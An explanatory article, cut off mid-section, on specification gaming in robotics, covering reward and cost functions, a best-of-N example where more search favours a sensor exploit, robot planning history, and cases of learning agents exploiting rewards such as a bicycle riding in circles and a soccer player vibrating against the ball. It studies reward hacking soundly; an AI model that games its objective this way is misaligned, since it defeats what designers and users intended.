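# Specification gaming in robotics and the shift from fixed reward functions to human intent

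## What a reward function is and how a robot can game it

Specification gaming is behaviour by a robot or other artificial agent that scores well on the stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. The stated objective is usually a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. Engineers write this rule or fit it to data, and build the robot to maximise the total of these numbers. In motion planning and control, they more often write a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Reward functions are central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives.

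### The objective of a robot that lifts a block

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a single block off a table. The *state* at any moment describes everything relevant to what happens next: the angles and speeds of the joints, the opening of the gripper, and the position of the block. An *action* is a command to the motors for the next fraction of a second. The *policy*, written π, is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state, and it may be partly random. Each action leads to a new state, and the reward function returns a number r for that step.

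One run of the robot therefore produces a sequence of rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the standard notation, in which the cumulative reward of a run, called the return, is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of the same reward now. Since grippers slip and blocks land in different places, one policy gives different returns on different runs. The objective is the average over those runs:

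J(π) = E[G]

The robot, or the algorithm that trains it, searches for the policy with the largest J(π). The formula includes nothing else about lifting. If the designer also cares about scratches on the table but the reward function has no term for them, scratching the table does not lower J.

The robot arm simulator robosuite has a cube-lifting task with two versions of the reward. In the sparse version, the arm earns 2.25 when it has lifted the cube and nothing otherwise. An untrained policy that moves at random will almost never lift the cube, so it has very little to learn from. The other version splits the 2.25 into between 0 and 1 for bringing the gripper to the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. Adding intermediate rewards like these to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping.

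Suppose the arm learns to park its gripper beside the cube and stay there. A robosuite run lasts 1,000 steps by default, so without discounting the parked arm collects nearly 1,000 in reward. An arm that takes 200 steps to lift the cube and then holds it collects 2.25 × 800 = 1,800 in the remaining steps alone. The parked arm has failed to find a policy that the reward function already scores higher, which is not gaming. This was the familiar kind of problem for most of the history of robotics, and the remedy is a better optimiser.

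### The proxy reward and the intended reward

A better optimiser is no remedy when the reward function favours the wrong policy. The function that the robot actually receives is the *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *intended reward*, meaning what the designer or user wants, which nobody may ever have written down. Skalse and colleagues call the intended reward the "true" one, and they call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

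J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the intended reward. The paper's example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning both other rooms, although the owner values the first result at 1 and the second at 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. Omitting a room is therefore sometimes harmless, but it takes some care to tell when. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is safe when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

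The paper's main theorem is that if the robot may use any policy at all, including policies that act partly at random, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. But the definition of unhackable is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however odd the policies are and however unlikely any robot is to arrive at them. The theorem therefore shows that nearly every proxy could mislead an optimiser, but not whether a particular robot will ever be misled.

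Engineers use proxies anyway because they often have no choice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, gives two reasons. The true objective may happen too rarely to learn from, such as a flailing arm lifting the cube, or it may be too hard to state precisely, such as politeness in conversation.

### Specification gaming and "reward hacking"

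The usual definition of specification gaming comes from a 2020 post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). *Specification gaming* defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". An arm that drops its block has failed in the ordinary way rather than gamed its specification, because it has met neither the literal objective nor the intended outcome.

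Their main example resembles the block-lifting robot. Researchers wanted a simulated arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up one block and placing it on another is difficult, and the arm instead flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned reward without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are much easier to see after the arm has flipped the block than before.

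Finding a loophole in the reward function can be a good sign to someone who develops learning algorithms, because it is evidence that the algorithm can maximise whatever objective it receives. But a robot that flips a block instead of stacking it is a problem for someone who wants stacked blocks.

Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking", and Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. They describe two overlapping forms. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it through behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules but useless. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but the agent gets around the task through a glitch or a missing constraint in its environment. The first form requires a new reward and the second a corrected environment, though Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment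 jointly define the task.

Writers also differ on when "reward hacking" occurs. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note that some use the term only for exploiting rewards during training, while others use it for exploiting any evaluation, including after training. "Specification gaming" is the safer term for robots because Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment and any shaping rewards as part of the specification, and a robot's flaw may well be in the simulator's physics or the position of a camera rather than in the reward formula.

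### Why a weak search hides a bad objective

Whether a robot finds the flaw in its objective depends partly on its *optimisation power*, meaning how thoroughly it can search for high-scoring behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer algorithm closer to what the designer intended.

Suppose the block-lifting robot makes random attempts in a simulator and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In 89% of attempts, it fails and the proxy reward is 0. In 10%, it lifts the block as intended and the proxy reward is 8. In 1%, it tips the block onto its edge in a way that makes the height sensor give a false reading, and the proxy reward is 10. The intended reward is 1 for a real lift and 0 for anything else.

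The exploit has the highest score, so the robot keeps it whenever at least one attempt out of N produces it. The chance that a single attempt is not an exploit is 0.99, and the chance that none of N attempts is an exploit is 0.99ᴺ. The robot keeps a failure only if every attempt fails. A real lift accounts for the rest:

- exploit: 1 − 0.99ᴺ
- failure: 0.89ᴺ
- intended lift: 0.99ᴺ − 0.89ᴺ

For 10 attempts, 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904 and 0.89¹⁰ is about 0.312, so the robot ends with an exploit about 10% of the time, a failure 31% of the time and a real lift 59% of the time. For 500 attempts, 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007, so the robot keeps the exploit more than 99% of the time.

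| Attempts | Failure | Intended lift | Exploit | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 31.2% | 59.3% | 9.6% | 5.7 |
| 23 | 6.9% | 72.5% | 20.6% | 7.9 |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 36.6% | 63.4% | 9.3 |
| 500 | practically 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 10.0 |

An engineer who watches the one-attempt robot sees it fail 89 times in 100 and do something strange with the sensor about once, so any sensible engineer would work on the failures. Increasing the attempts from 1 to 10 seems to confirm that choice, because real lifts become almost six times as common. Real lifts peak at 23 attempts, and from 69 attempts onward the robot is more likely to keep the exploit than a real lift. The average proxy reward rises throughout, so an engineer who reads only the score has no sign that anything has changed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally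 defines reward hacking by the same pattern, as occurring when the true reward falls beyond some threshold of optimisation while the proxy reward continues to increase. In this example, the threshold is 23 attempts.

The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the exploit outscores the real lift. If the exploit had earned 7 instead of 10, the robot would keep it only when no attempt produced a real lift. That happens about 4% of the time with 10 attempts and practically never with 500, so more search would have fixed the problem. More optimisation does harm only when the proxy scores some unintended behaviour highest.

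The robot must also be capable of the exploit, because if the chance is zero, more attempts won't help. In the example, attempts are independent and have fixed odds, but a robot that learns builds on whatever scored well before. It might find the exploit much sooner than the table suggests, or settle into ordinary lifting and never find it. The example also assumes that nobody inspects the winning attempt and repairs the sensor.

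The exploit column depends only on the 1% and the number of attempts, not on the robot's skill at lifting. If the clumsy robot were replaced with one that lifts the block properly 90% of the time and fails 9% of the time, the new robot would still produce the exploit 1% of the time with one attempt, and would still keep it in more than 99% of cases with 500 attempts. Skill does affect how likely an engineer is to notice the exploit. In 100 attempts, an engineer with 9 failures to explain is more likely to notice the one odd success than an engineer with 89. A bad objective can therefore stay hidden because weak search rarely finds the exploit or because frequent failures draw attention away from it.

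Keeping the best of N attempts is also a real method of robot control. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the scoring systems that engineers attach to robot policies, covers robots that generate several candidate actions, score them and carry out the highest-scoring one. In *DiVeR* (2026), the robot's policy proposes short sequences of movements from a camera image and a written instruction, and a learned scoring function picks one. These scorers are proxies too, and in the tests in *RoboMonkey* (2025), one of them chose worse actions once it had more than 8 candidates.

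The historical claim follows the same pattern as the example. For decades robots failed at their tasks so often that engineers had little reason to ask whether they had specified the right objective. Then more powerful optimisation exposed the problem. The roboticist Anca Dragan, who went on to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, describes her own change of mind this way in two talks, *Optimized Misalignment* (2023) and *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). Her account is plausible, but the example suggests where it might be wrong. Even a clumsy robot can try many behaviours when it has a small task and thousands of trials, so if its reward had a flaw within reach, it could have found that flaw long before machines became good at anything difficult.

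## Robots that could not do the task, 1960s to 2015

In 2023, Dragan said that early in her career she didn't worry about objectives because robots "just didn't work". Everyone knew the robot was supposed to pick up the object without hitting anything, but it would fail to pick it up and hit things. Researchers therefore concentrated on optimising and treated the reward function as something that "falls from the sky". That description largely fits the objectives engineers wrote between the 1960s and 2015, although some engineers took more trouble over them than the phrase suggests.

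### Goals as logical formulas

Shakey was a mobile robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute worked on from 1966 to 1972. It could plan routes and rearrange simple objects, according to Nilsson's *Shakey The Robot* (1984). Its planning program, STRIPS, accepted goals as logical formulas. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, write the task "push a box to place b" as

∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b))

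which is true when some object u is a box and is at b.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) works through a similar task. The robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, and the goal is for some box to be in R1. STRIPS has a list of facts about the rooms and a description of each action, including what must be true beforehand and which facts the action adds or removes. It first tries to prove the goal from the current facts and fails, since no box is in R1. It then looks for an action that would put a box in R1 and finds pushing the box through the door. The robot must be in R2 with the box to do this, so getting to R2 becomes a new goal, and going through the door achieves it. The finished plan is to go through the door to R2 and push the box into R1.

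A formula like this is either true or false, so it doesn't rank one successful plan above another. A plan that scrapes the box along the door frame satisfies it as well as one that doesn't. The formula also doesn't specify which box the user wants. These gaps did little harm because STRIPS could only combine actions that engineers had programmed in advance, which left few strange ways to get a box into R1.

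The robot's main difficulty was carrying out the plan. Fikes and colleagues write that a real-world robot often has to repeat part of its plan because the first attempt failed, and they describe a separate program that monitors the plan for this reason. In their opening example, the robot pushes a box to a window, climbs on it, closes the window and turns off a light. They explain in a footnote that the example is imaginary because the real robot could not close windows or turn off lights.

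### Quadratic costs and smooth paths

A goal that is only true or false gives no guidance on how hard to drive a motor. For this, control engineers used a cost that grows with the robot's error. The standard choice for a single joint is to add up, over all time steps,

q·x² + r·u²

where x is the distance between the joint and its target, u is the motor command, and q and r are weights that the engineer picks. A large q relative to r gives fast, forceful corrections, and a small q gives slow, gentle ones. If the joint responds linearly, meaning that doubling a command doubles its effect, the best command is simply a multiple of the current error, and the engineer can work out that multiple in advance.

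Engineers square the error in large part for this convenience, but the result rarely matches exactly how much people care about each error. Suppose a gripper should stop 2 cm above a table. Squared error penalizes stopping 3 cm too high and aiming 3 cm too low equally, although only the second makes the gripper hit the table.

Obstacles are hard to fit into a formula of this kind. Many planners for robot arms looked for any path without collisions and smoothed it afterwards. Ratliff, Zucker and colleagues (2009), in *CHOMP*, instead put smoothness and obstacles into one cost and improved the whole path at once. The cost of a path ξ is

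U(ξ) = f_prior(ξ) + f_obs(ξ)

The term f_prior penalises fast or jerky motion:

f_prior(ξ) = ½ Σ w_d ‖K_d ξ + e_d‖²

Here ξ is the list of joint positions at successive moments, and K_d and e_d turn that list into velocities (d = 1), accelerations (d = 2) and so on. The weight w_d sets how much each counts. If only velocity counts and its weight is 1, a joint that turns 30° in three steps of 10° gets a penalty of ½(10² + 10² + 10²) = 150. A joint that makes the whole turn in one step and stays still for the other two gets ½ × 30² = 450.

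The term f_obs penalises every point on the robot's body that comes within a chosen distance ε of an obstacle. If d(x) is the distance from the point x to the nearest obstacle, and is negative inside the obstacle, the penalty c(x) is

- 0 if d(x) is greater than ε
- (d(x) − ε)² / 2ε if d(x) is between 0 and ε
- ε/2 − d(x) if d(x) is less than 0

With ε = 10 cm, the penalty is 1.25 for a point 5 cm from a shelf, 5 for a point that touches the shelf, and 10 for a point 5 cm inside it.

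Ratliff and colleagues noticed that if CHOMP summed these penalties over time, the arm could lower its total penalty by rushing through the places where it was closest to obstacles. Over a 20 cm stretch with a penalty of 5 throughout, an arm moving at 10 cm per second takes 2 seconds and accumulates a total penalty of 10, while an arm moving at 40 cm per second accumulates only 2.5. Ratliff and colleagues therefore multiplied each penalty by the speed of the point on the arm, which makes the total 5 × 20 = 100 at any speed. They present this loophole as a reason for the design, not as something an arm had done, but it is the kind that specification gaming exploits.

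In a test on a robot arm in a household scene, CHOMP planned paths between every pair of 15 arm positions, chosen for jobs such as taking an object from a table or putting one on a shelf. It found a collision-free path for 99 of the 105 pairs. Its cost function covered the arm's own body but not what the hand was carrying, so the best path would have been the same for a full cup of coffee as for an empty one. With six problems still ending in collisions, avoiding collisions was a more pressing concern than preventing spills.

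CHOMP also had little room to exploit its cost function. The engineers fixed the start and end of each path, so the planner could not lower the cost by never reaching for the object. It usually started with a straight-line path and improved it in small steps, which made a far-fetched solution unlikely.

### Tuning the weights by watching the robot

Any cost function with several terms needs weights, and engineers had no theory for choosing them. In the motion planner CHOMP, larger smoothness weights make the motion smoother but bring the robot closer to obstacles. Ratliff and colleagues found that the preference for smooth paths sometimes caused extra collisions, and they made a small numerical correction to reduce them.

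*Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes how engineers usually set the costs for off-road robots. They wrote a formula that turned features of the ground, such as the height of objects or the density of vegetation, into a cost for driving over it. Then they ran the robot or a simulation, watched where it went, and changed the numbers until it drove well. Silver and colleagues call this one of the "black arts" of mobile robotics.

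Suppose the robot gets a penalty of 1 per metre on grass and w per metre through bushes, and it can either cross 10 m of bushes or drive 16 m around them on grass. It crosses the bushes if 10w is less than 16, which means w is below 1.6. An engineer who sees the robot avoid thin shrubs it could easily have flattened will lower w. If the robot then gets stuck in a thicket, the engineer has to raise w again, or add a feature that distinguishes shrubs from thickets and check that the change hasn't spoiled the robot's behaviour elsewhere.

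Silver and colleagues worked on Crusher, an off-road vehicle that could cross ditches and large boulders. Its engineers spent more than three years redesigning and retuning the cost function for its onboard sensors. They recorded 145 changes to the function's structure and more than 300 to its parameters. Silver and colleagues estimate that these changes took hundreds of hours, and only people who knew both the perception and the planning software in detail could make them. When a robot drove over something it should have avoided, even these people could not easily tell whether the perception, the planner or the cost function was at fault.

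The problem also arose in parking lots, not only on rough ground. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*, a paper on a robotic car, reports that engineers typically had to set the trade-offs between cost terms carefully by hand to get good results.

Dragan co-wrote the longer version of CHOMP (Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues, 2013), and in *Anca Dragan*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, she said she had been tuning cost functions for ten years. She would think of some situations that seemed representative and adjust the reward function until the best behaviour in those situations was the behaviour she wanted. Nothing guaranteed good behaviour in a situation she hadn't thought of, and she admitted that she had ignored this for a while. Someone who tunes a robot this way is repeatedly correcting its objective, though it may feel more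 like debugging.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge finals

The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, held in Pomona, California, in June 2015, publicly tested what robots could do. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had organised the competition after the Fukushima nuclear accident to encourage the development of robots for disaster response. Over two days, 23 teams competed on a course with eight tasks and a one-hour time limit. Each robot had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, complete a surprise task such as moving a plug from one socket to another, get past rubble or rough ground, and climb stairs.

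Three teams completed all eight tasks, as Crowe (2015) reports in *7 Things We Learned After the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. The South Korean team KAIST won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds with its robot DRC-HUBO, which could walk on two legs or kneel and roll on wheels. IHMC Robotics took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue took 55 minutes and 15 seconds. A team whose robot fell could ask for a reset, with a 10-minute penalty.

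Most of the humanoids at the DARPA Robotics Challenge fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again, according to Atkeson, Babu and colleagues in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*. Tartan Rescue's CHIMP, which had tracks as well as legs, was the only robot to get up after a fall. IHMC's robot fell twice in its first run and completed the course in its second, according to Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

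IEEE Spectrum described the winning run as flawless, but the magazine's task-by-task account includes some behaviour an owner might object to. DRC-HUBO gave the valve two full turns when the task required one. While trying to grasp a drill, it knocked down another, which it later had to push out of its path with its knees. The team still got full marks because the competition scored completed tasks and time.

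People directed all these robots from a distance, over a communications link that the organisers deliberately degraded. According to Atkeson and colleagues, no robot was fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled. Operators typically marked a target in a camera image or laser scan, and software planned the movements and kept the robot balanced. On legged robots, the operator could usually adjust the footsteps. KAIST's operators indicated where to cut the wall, and DRC-HUBO then cut it by itself. Most teams' software had only one plan for each task, and no robot could take an instruction such as "turn valve 204" and work out how to do it.

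Atkeson and colleagues, who competed on team WPI-CMU, asked other teams what had gone wrong. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a failed task, a reset or a long delay. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU had software bugs that extensive testing had missed. Small changes from practice conditions also caused trouble. KAIST struggled with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and the AIST-NEDO robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by 4 cm. WPI-CMU's own robot, an Atlas humanoid, ran for only hours or at most days between hardware failures.

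None of these causes involves a robot successfully pursuing the wrong objective. The closest is WPI-CMU's complaint about the software that calculated the arm's joint angles. The team found it hard to tune the software so that the hand reached its target without the arm moving wildly. However, the evidence comes mostly from teams explaining their errors, and they had little reason to report a robot that completed a task in an undesirable way, so KAIST's fallen drill, for example, would probably have been left out.

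### Three ways that failure can hide a bad objective

A robot that drops an object has failed under every plausible objective. One person may want a cup moved quickly, and another may want it kept upright and away from a laptop, but they disagree only about runs in which the cup arrives. If the robot succeeds in 5 runs out of 100, the other 95 do little to distinguish the two objectives. Very simple surroundings have a similar effect. Silver and colleagues point out that where there are only clear obstacles and open ground, many different cost functions produce nearly the same behaviour. If a wall replaces the bushes in the earlier example, the robot drives around it whether the wall costs 5 per metre or 5,000. This explanation best fits Dragan's remark about picking things up without hitting anything.

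In another 2023 talk, which Brown describes in *AI agents that do what we want*, Dragan said that early robots needed simplified objectives so that they could optimise them effectively. The squared error is one such simplification. WPI-CMU simplified the planning problem too. Its software used a rough model of the robot for long-term goals and a full model only for the next step, because using the full model throughout took too much computation. An engineer who already knows that an objective leaves things out will not be surprised by odd behaviour, and will probably hope for a faster planner that can handle the missing terms before asking whether anyone could write those terms correctly.

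People supplied the intent that the objective lacked. Crusher's engineers did so between test drives, and the operators in Pomona did so during the run. Before programming DRC-HUBO to get out of the vehicle, KAIST's leader, Jun Ho Oh, got in and out of it several times to see which movements he needed. People also decided how to trade speed against caution, which is a question about objectives. CHIMP's operators tried to go as fast as possible, and their robot fell. WPI-CMU went for points and did not rush, and its robot finished its first run without falling, only about 30 seconds inside the limit. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that fast movement itself made robots fall, but hurrying did cause operators to make mistakes.

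These explanations differ on when the problem would become visible. If dropped objects were hiding it, better hands and sensors could expose it without any improvement in optimisation. If engineers had been simplifying objectives because optimisers were weak, stronger optimisers would expose it. If operators were filling the gaps, it would appear when a robot had to work without them. Dragan mainly emphasises optimisation, but a stronger optimiser would not have repaired an Atlas robot's forearm or stopped an operator from making a mistake.

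### Dragan's other recollections

Dragan's accounts of her early career are hard to reconcile. In one, she did not worry about objectives until AlphaGo. But in the abstract of a 2025 talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, she describes an intuition in graduate school that "what to optimize was the deeper and harder question" (Dragan, *What to optimize for*).

Dragan's doctoral research supports the 2025 version. She did her PhD at Carnegie Mellon on legible motion planning, according to the biographical page *Anca Dragan*. A legible motion lets an observer guess early what the robot is reaching for. If two cups stand side by side, the shortest path to the left cup begins much like the shortest path to the right one, so a legible arm first swings out to the left. A planner that minimises length would reject this longer path, so Dragan had to change what the arm optimised. She also worked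 on robot arms that inferred which object a human operator was trying to reach and helped with the movement.

Both recollections could be true. On the 2020 podcast, Dragan said she used to think rewards were hard to specify for robots that interact with people, because such a robot has to satisfy whoever is using it. She later realised they are hard to specify even for a robot working alone. As a student, then, she may have thought a great deal about what people want from a robot near them while taking the objective of an ordinary grasping task for granted.

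All of these are recollections, and each suits the talk in which she gave it. Papers from the time are better evidence of what roboticists thought. Ratliff and colleagues closed a loophole in their cost function in 2009. A year later, Silver and colleagues complained that cost functions had received too little attention, and that authors usually said only that they had tuned theirs by hand to perform well. Both groups included researchers at Carnegie Mellon, where Dragan was studying, so researchers around her knew about problems with cost functions. But Silver and colleagues were concerned with wasted effort and poor driving, and did not discuss a capable robot exploiting its objective. Researchers whose robots learned by trial and error had more reason to consider such exploitation, and a 2013 survey of robot learning warned that learning algorithms exploit rewards in ways their designers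 do not expect.

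## Learning robots that exploited their rewards, 1994 to 2013

Planners such as CHOMP started from a sensible path and improved it in small steps. A machine that learns by trial and error may begin by moving at random and keep whatever scores well, so it can end up doing something its designers never considered. By 1994, researchers were already describing learning machines that exploited their rewards. Most of these machines existed only in simulation.

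### Creatures that gained speed by falling

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of rectangular blocks. A genetic algorithm, which searches by imitating natural selection, designed both their bodies and the controllers that moved their joints. A typical population had 300 creatures. The algorithm tested each one in a physics simulator for perhaps 10 seconds, kept the best-scoring fifth, and replaced the rest with mutated copies and combinations of the survivors. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a 32-processor computer and could test about 24,000 designs.

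For walking, the score was the creature's horizontal speed, so a creature could score highly by falling over. For example, if a thin tower 10 m tall toppled during a 10-second test, its centre of mass would start 5 m up and end 5 m to one side. The tower would average 0.5 m per second horizontally and outscore a creature that walked at 0.4 m per second. Sims kept the same score but let every creature collapse before its test began. He switched off friction and muscle forces until the centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tower would already be lying on the ground when scoring started.

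Sims wrote other precautions into the score. He scored swimming by the greatest distance from the starting point, so going in circles earned little. He also gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so a creature could not do well by pushing off once and drifting.

Sims also warned that if a bug or even a rounding error in the simulator gave the creatures free energy, they would inevitably find it. He thought this an amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the web page for the project's video, offers outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, includes creatures that clapped their body parts together to draw energy from faulty collision detection.

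The same list has later examples from simulation. In 1998 Feldt evolved a program for landing aircraft, and it produced forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect score. In 2008 Krcah bred creatures for jumping and scored them by the height of the block that had started closest to the ground. They grew a long vertical pole and flipped over, which lifted that block without a jump. Sims had used a similar rule, easily confused with Krcah's, that scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part, which stays at zero as long as any part touches the ground.

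### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set a learning agent the problems of balancing a simulated bicycle and then riding it to a goal. Randløv (1998) explains the balancing part in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, an article for a Danish physics magazine. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's tilt, how the tilt was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. The only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over.

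In one run, the agent's longest bicycle ride in its first 151 attempts was 7 m. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

Riding to a goal needed more guidance, so in their first experiments Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point, and they recognised that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour. Klassen (2016) quotes the passage in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Later retellings are less exact. For example, *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the bicycle as circling the goal.

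Suppose the goal is 1,000 m away and the agent earns 1 point for every metre the bicycle gets closer. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points and ends the ride. If the bicycle instead circles with a radius of 30 m, it gets about 60 m closer during half of each lap and the same distance farther away during the other half. The agent loses no points for moving away, so it earns about 60 points per lap. After 17 laps it has more points than it would have earned by reaching the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

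The obvious fix is to subtract a point for every metre in the wrong direction, so that the points for a lap add up to zero. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get the bicycle to its goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bicycle reached a target 1,000 m from the start, with one neural network to balance it and another to steer. The paper adds that about 20 years later, a single agent with a more advanced algorithm learned both skills without this kind of staged help.

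### A soccer player and a Lego robot

In the soccer case, David Andre and Astro Teller were training a player and rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. According to the online post *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, the player stayed next to the ball and "vibrated" to touch it as often as possible. The post doesn't describe a fix. Andre and Teller told Stuart Russell about the case privately, and *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) then reported it.

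The player was probably simulated, although the post calls it a robot. Andre and Teller's *Evolving Team Darwin United* describes a team with no physical players, entered in the simulator competition at RoboCup, an international robot soccer tournament.

The fourth machine was certainly physical. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran the Sarsa learning algorithm on board a small Lego robot. He gave it two learning tasks and got different results on them. *Specification Gaming Examples*, which credits Vamplew himself for its entry, describes a robot that was supposed to follow a line. It could turn left, turn right or move forward, and was rewarded for staying on the track. It learned to back up along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track around a curve.

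None of the robot's three actions was a command to reverse, so Vamplew had little reason to expect it to drive backwards. A reward for progress along the track, with a matching penalty for going back, would probably have prevented this. The robot learned the exploit on a toy's processor with only three actions to choose from, so the exploit can't have needed much optimisation power.

### The shaping theorem

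The bicycle and soccer rewards had a similar fault. The designers wanted the bicycle to reach its goal and the soccer player to score, and in each case they added a bonus for something that usually leads to that result. Ng and colleagues worked out which bonuses can be added without changing which policy is best.

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Promising states get a high potential and unpromising ones a low potential. When the robot moves from s to a new state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

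F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is simply the change in potential. The robot earns points when it moves to a better state and gives them back when it returns.

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the robot ends where it started, s_T and s₀ are the same state, so the total is zero and the lap earns nothing extra, however long or complicated it is.

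A small example, adapted from Klassen, shows how a careless bonus can go wrong. A road has four positions, A, B, C and D, with the goal just past D. Each step between positions scores −1, and the step from D to the goal scores 100, so the straight route from A scores 100 − 3 = 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each forward step between positions but forgets about backward steps. Going from A to B now scores 2 and going back scores −1, so the agent gains 1 point from each round trip.

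The designer could instead set the potentials of A, B, C and D at −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal's potential at 0. A forward step between positions still gains 3, but a backward step now loses 3.

| Route from A | Original reward | With the careless bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| To B and back once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| To B and back 100 times, then to the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

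With the careless bonus, no route is best, because one more trip to B and back always adds a point. The potential adds exactly 9 to the original score of every route to the goal, so their order stays the same.

Discounting can hide this flaw. If γ is 0.99, looping between A and B forever is worth about 51 with the careless bonus, while the straight route is worth about 103, so the best policy still heads for the goal. If γ is 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the straight route about 106. An engineer who raised γ to give later rewards more weight would therefore expose the exploit without changing the reward function.

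The theorem also covers discounted rewards. The discounted sum of the bonuses is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and over a long run the first term shrinks towards zero, provided the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. A robot therefore gains no advantage from standing still, even in a state where doing so earns a bonus at every step. Suppose the state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.99. Each step earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, for a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. A robot that goes from the same state to a goal with a potential of 0 also collects a discounted total of 10 in bonuses on the way.

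Klassen points out that the same shift applies to every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original. When rewards are not discounted, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state, after which it can earn no more reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change without this form, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. A bonus without this form can still be harmless in a particular task, as the careless bonus was with γ at 0.99, but this is not guaranteed.

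### Choosing a potential

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. The ideal potential for each state is the total expected reward from that state under the best policy, but a designer who knew that would have almost solved the problem already. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used an estimate. An agent had to cross a grid and received a reward of −1 for each step. Each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated that a move brings the agent about 0.8 squares closer to the goal, so they gave a square 8 steps away a potential of −8/0.8 = −10.

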